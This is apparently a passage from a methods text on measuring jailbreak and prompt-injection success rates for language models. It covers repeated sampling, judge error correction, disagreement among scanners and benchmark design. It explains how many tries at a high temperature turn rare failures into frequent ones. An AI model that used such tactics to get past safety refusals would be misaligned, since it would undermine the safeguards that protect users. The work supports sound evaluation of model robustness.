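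Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. One setting, *temperature*, controls how random the choice of words is. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the success rate over 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

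They also tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending 160 unmodified requests from an earlier benchmark to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier benchmark, which compared 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each, the best method scored 88% on this model and most of the others scored less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical. The benchmark's baseline gave each unmodified request only one try and scored 31%. Many methods will beat that with 50 tries, so a fair baseline gives the unmodified requests as many tries as the attack.

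Llama 2 dates from 2023, but repetition still matters for newer models. VentureBeat reports figures from the *system card*, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They show how often a prompt injection attack succeeded against an agent that operates a graphical interface:

| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
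| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If every test scenario had a 17.8% chance of success on each independent attempt, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The actual rise was much slower, which suggests that the attack succeeds easily in some scenarios but fails many times in others, so the one-attempt rate would have been a poor basis for predicting the rates after more attempts. Success also depends on the setting, as the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

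Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8 also gives results for several numbers of attempts, including 1, 10 and 100 on one benchmark. VentureBeat compared four developers and found that only Anthropic reported results this way.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that malicious instructions hidden in content an agent processes succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Sol's 3.77% and Claude Opus 4.6's 17.8% do not establish that Sol is safer, because the two developers used different tests and an average rate doesn't measure how well a model holds up against an attacker who keeps trying.

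One large run is enough to calculate the rate for any smaller number of tries. If c of the n saved responses to a request are successes, the chance that k responses drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes among 100 responses, this gives 2% for one try, 19% for ten and 75% for 50. Averaging over all requests gives a curve of ASR against the number of tries, much like a robustness curve. The formula doesn't apply to attacks that learn from earlier responses, because their later tries differ from their earlier ones.

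### How a judge's errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that meet the stated criterion. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes.

Among N responses, there are αN real successes, and the judge counts TPR × αN of them. It also counts FPR × (1 − α)N of the failures. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

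expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

and solving for the true rate gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the expected ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. The error rates behind these figures are as follows:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR | Corrected rate |
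|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% | (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% | (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% |

A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to have the same TPR and FPR on both systems, not just the same accuracy. Otherwise, the evaluator has to correct each system's attack success rate separately.

Dividing by TPR − FPR in the correction magnifies sampling error, and the corrected ASR is negative if the measured ASR is below the FPR. The formula also covers only single responses, and false positives accumulate over many tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, independently each time, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have an expected measured ASR of 63% over 100 tries.

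Nguyen and colleagues' repeated requests show how much this can matter. They sent 50 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model. With one try per request, all three of their judges gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 tries, the results were:

| Judge | ASR over 100 tries |
|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3, a language model, with scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

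The first judge counts any response that contains none of the listed phrases as a success, including incoherent text. The manual reading was informal, but it suggests repetition produced some harmful answers. The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

The Qwen3 judge follows a published set of instructions called StrongREJECT. It gives a refusal 0 points. It rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), and calculates

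score = (s + c − 2) / 8

Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes. A one-point change in one of the judge's ratings can turn a failure into a success, since ratings of 3 and 3 give exactly 0.5 and ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625.

They also compared eight attacks on three models. One family of attacks, which uses less widely spoken languages, had the highest average ASR of the eight (96.0%) when judged by the phrase list and the lowest (2.7%) when judged by Qwen3. They read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 merely repeated the request in English. These responses contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker either.

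Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. The language attacks had a higher success rate with the classifier (62.7%) than with Qwen3, but another attack scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with Qwen3. This may be because the judges score stories or text in several languages differently.

### Eight judges on the same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on *red teaming*, the practice of testing a model by attacking it. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR), but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harmful.

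They then gave eight judges from this literature the same 1,040 responses, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model, all under the same attack. One researcher labelled every response using a written criterion, and found 48 successes. In the next table, the TPR and FPR were calculated from the judges' errors against those labels, over both models:

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | TPR | FPR |
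|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 27% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 85% | 2.4% |
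| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 81% | 0.8% |

The measured attack success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agree on 89% of the responses, but mostly because nearly all attacks failed. The other 11% contain 39 of the 48 labelled successes.

When real successes are rare, even a low FPR can account for a large share of the counted successes. The phrase list misclassifies only 2.7% of the failures as successes, but those 27 responses make up 40% of the successes it counts.

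A judge can get the overall rate right while getting individual verdicts wrong. The judge that scores from 1 to 5 gives the same overall rate as the human labels, 4.6%, because it misses 16 successes and wrongly counts 16 failures as successes. Its rate also depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as a success. If only a 5 counts, as in some papers, the rate falls to 1.3%. The cutoff hardly matters for the judge that scores from 0 to 10, because most of its scores are near 0 or 10.

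Llama 2 is more vulnerable than Llama 3 according to one judge, the HarmBench classifier (4.4% versus 1.9%), but less vulnerable according to another, OpenAI Moderation (3.5% versus 7.7%). The human labels show little difference between the models. After Wan and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons, the OpenAI Moderation difference is statistically significant but the HarmBench difference is not.

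The judges' errors on each model explain the contradiction. The HarmBench classifier finds 17 of the 22 labelled successes for Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 for Llama 3. Most of the successes it misses are answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flags 11 responses from Llama 2 and 34 from Llama 3, and 32 of those 34 appear to be refusals. OpenAI Moderation receives only the response, and many of these refusals mention bombs or weapons.

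Correcting the HarmBench rates with HarmBench's overall TPR and FPR would make the comparison worse by widening the gap between the models, to 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. The evaluator has to measure the judge's errors separately for each model, which requires enough labelled successes from each. Even with all 48 labelled successes, the 95% interval for the phrase list's TPR is 73% to 93%.

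The human labels are an imperfect standard because they come from one person and the criterion includes choices that others might make differently. For weapons or hacking, a response with steps towards the goal counts as a success even if the steps wouldn't fully work, but fake news counts only if it could plausibly cause harm. "True rate" therefore means the rate under a stated criterion. Large differences are much less sensitive to these choices. Wan and colleagues also ran a second, far stronger attack, and its success rate was at least 58 points higher than the first attack's on both models under all eight judges.

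### Judges in automated scanners

Companies can test a model with a *scanner*, a program that runs many kinds of attack and reports a success rate for each. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, examined the judges in Garak, a popular open-source scanner. Most follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain phrases. Erez and colleagues had a language model judge the same responses. It disagreed with Garak's judges on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. In the "Misleading" category, they disagreed on 97%, so the reported success rate depends almost entirely on which judge the scanner uses.

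Because disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, Erez and colleagues used a third model as a verifier. They first compared its labels with a person's on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 93%. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges matched the verifier on 72% of responses, while the replacement judge matched it on 89%.

Garak's rules did better than the replacement judge in four of the 22 categories, and the replacement's agreement with the verifier ranged from 59.5% to 100%. A good average is therefore weak evidence that a judge works for a particular kind of attack. A majority vote among three language models was slightly less accurate than the best of the three alone.

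Erez and colleagues report that a category's attack success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. They set the width of each category's range by how often the judge and the verifier disagree, so the range shows how far the rate would move if all the judge's errors went the same way. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

### Are the requests really harmful?

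A test is invalid if its requests are harmless, even with a perfect judge. The benchmark of 17 jailbreak methods has ten requests in each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of large AI providers. In some categories, such as adult content, sending each request once, unmodified, succeeded for at least 80% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

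A detailed review of the benchmark's political activities category found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline, often because they were questions about whether the model could do something rather than instructions to do it, and two were clearly acceptable. A model that refused only the clear violation and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. The benchmark's finding that jailbreaks succeeded on more than 80% of these requests therefore doesn't show that the models broke the policy that often.

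A model that refuses every request, harmful or not, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, so evaluators should also report how often a model helps with harmless requests, the counterpart of clean accuracy. Only three of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review measured any kind of usefulness.

### Rates for harm categories

A success rate for one category can show where a model needs work, but it is very imprecise when based on ten requests. If eight succeed, the 95% Wilson interval is about 49% to 94%. The difference between eight successes out of ten in one category and three out of ten in another is not significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.07).

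As with image classes, chance widens the measured gap between the categories with the highest and lowest attack success rates. If all 16 categories had a true success rate of 50%, the measured gap would still average about 54 percentage points.

Repeating each request doesn't solve this problem. Suppose fifty tries at each of ten requests produce 400 successes in 500 responses. If the responses are treated as independent, the interval is about 76% to 83%, which is far too narrow for a claim about the whole category. More tries improve the estimate for these ten requests, but a claim about fraud or hate speech in general needs more requests.

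Categories can also differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. If the first category has a higher ASR, that may be because its requests are easier for the model to answer. Comparing the two rates makes more sense if both sets of requests are samples of what people ask the model, because the rates then describe how often it fails in use.

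The overall ASR is an average of the category rates, weighted by the number of requests in each, just as overall robust accuracy is weighted by class size. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested seven models on 1,000 requests about illegal activities and 500 for offensive content. They report the plain average of the two rates. For three of the models, the last column gives the rate over all 1,500 requests, calculated from their results:

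| Model | Illegal activities | Offensive content | Plain average | All 1,500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 97.4% | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 84.6% | 64.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 61.6% |

GPT-4o Mini is the most vulnerable of the three models by the plain average across categories, but the least vulnerable over all requests. The order of the three reverses completely when requests about illegal activities make up about 55% of the total. A benchmark's designer could therefore reverse the ranking just by writing more requests of one kind, without any change to the models.

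A developer who knows roughly what attackers ask for can weight each category's success rate to match. If an attacker wants only offensive content, the success rates are 97.4% for GPT-4o Mini, 84.6% for GPT-5 and 66.0% for GPT-4o, regardless of the mix of categories in the benchmark.
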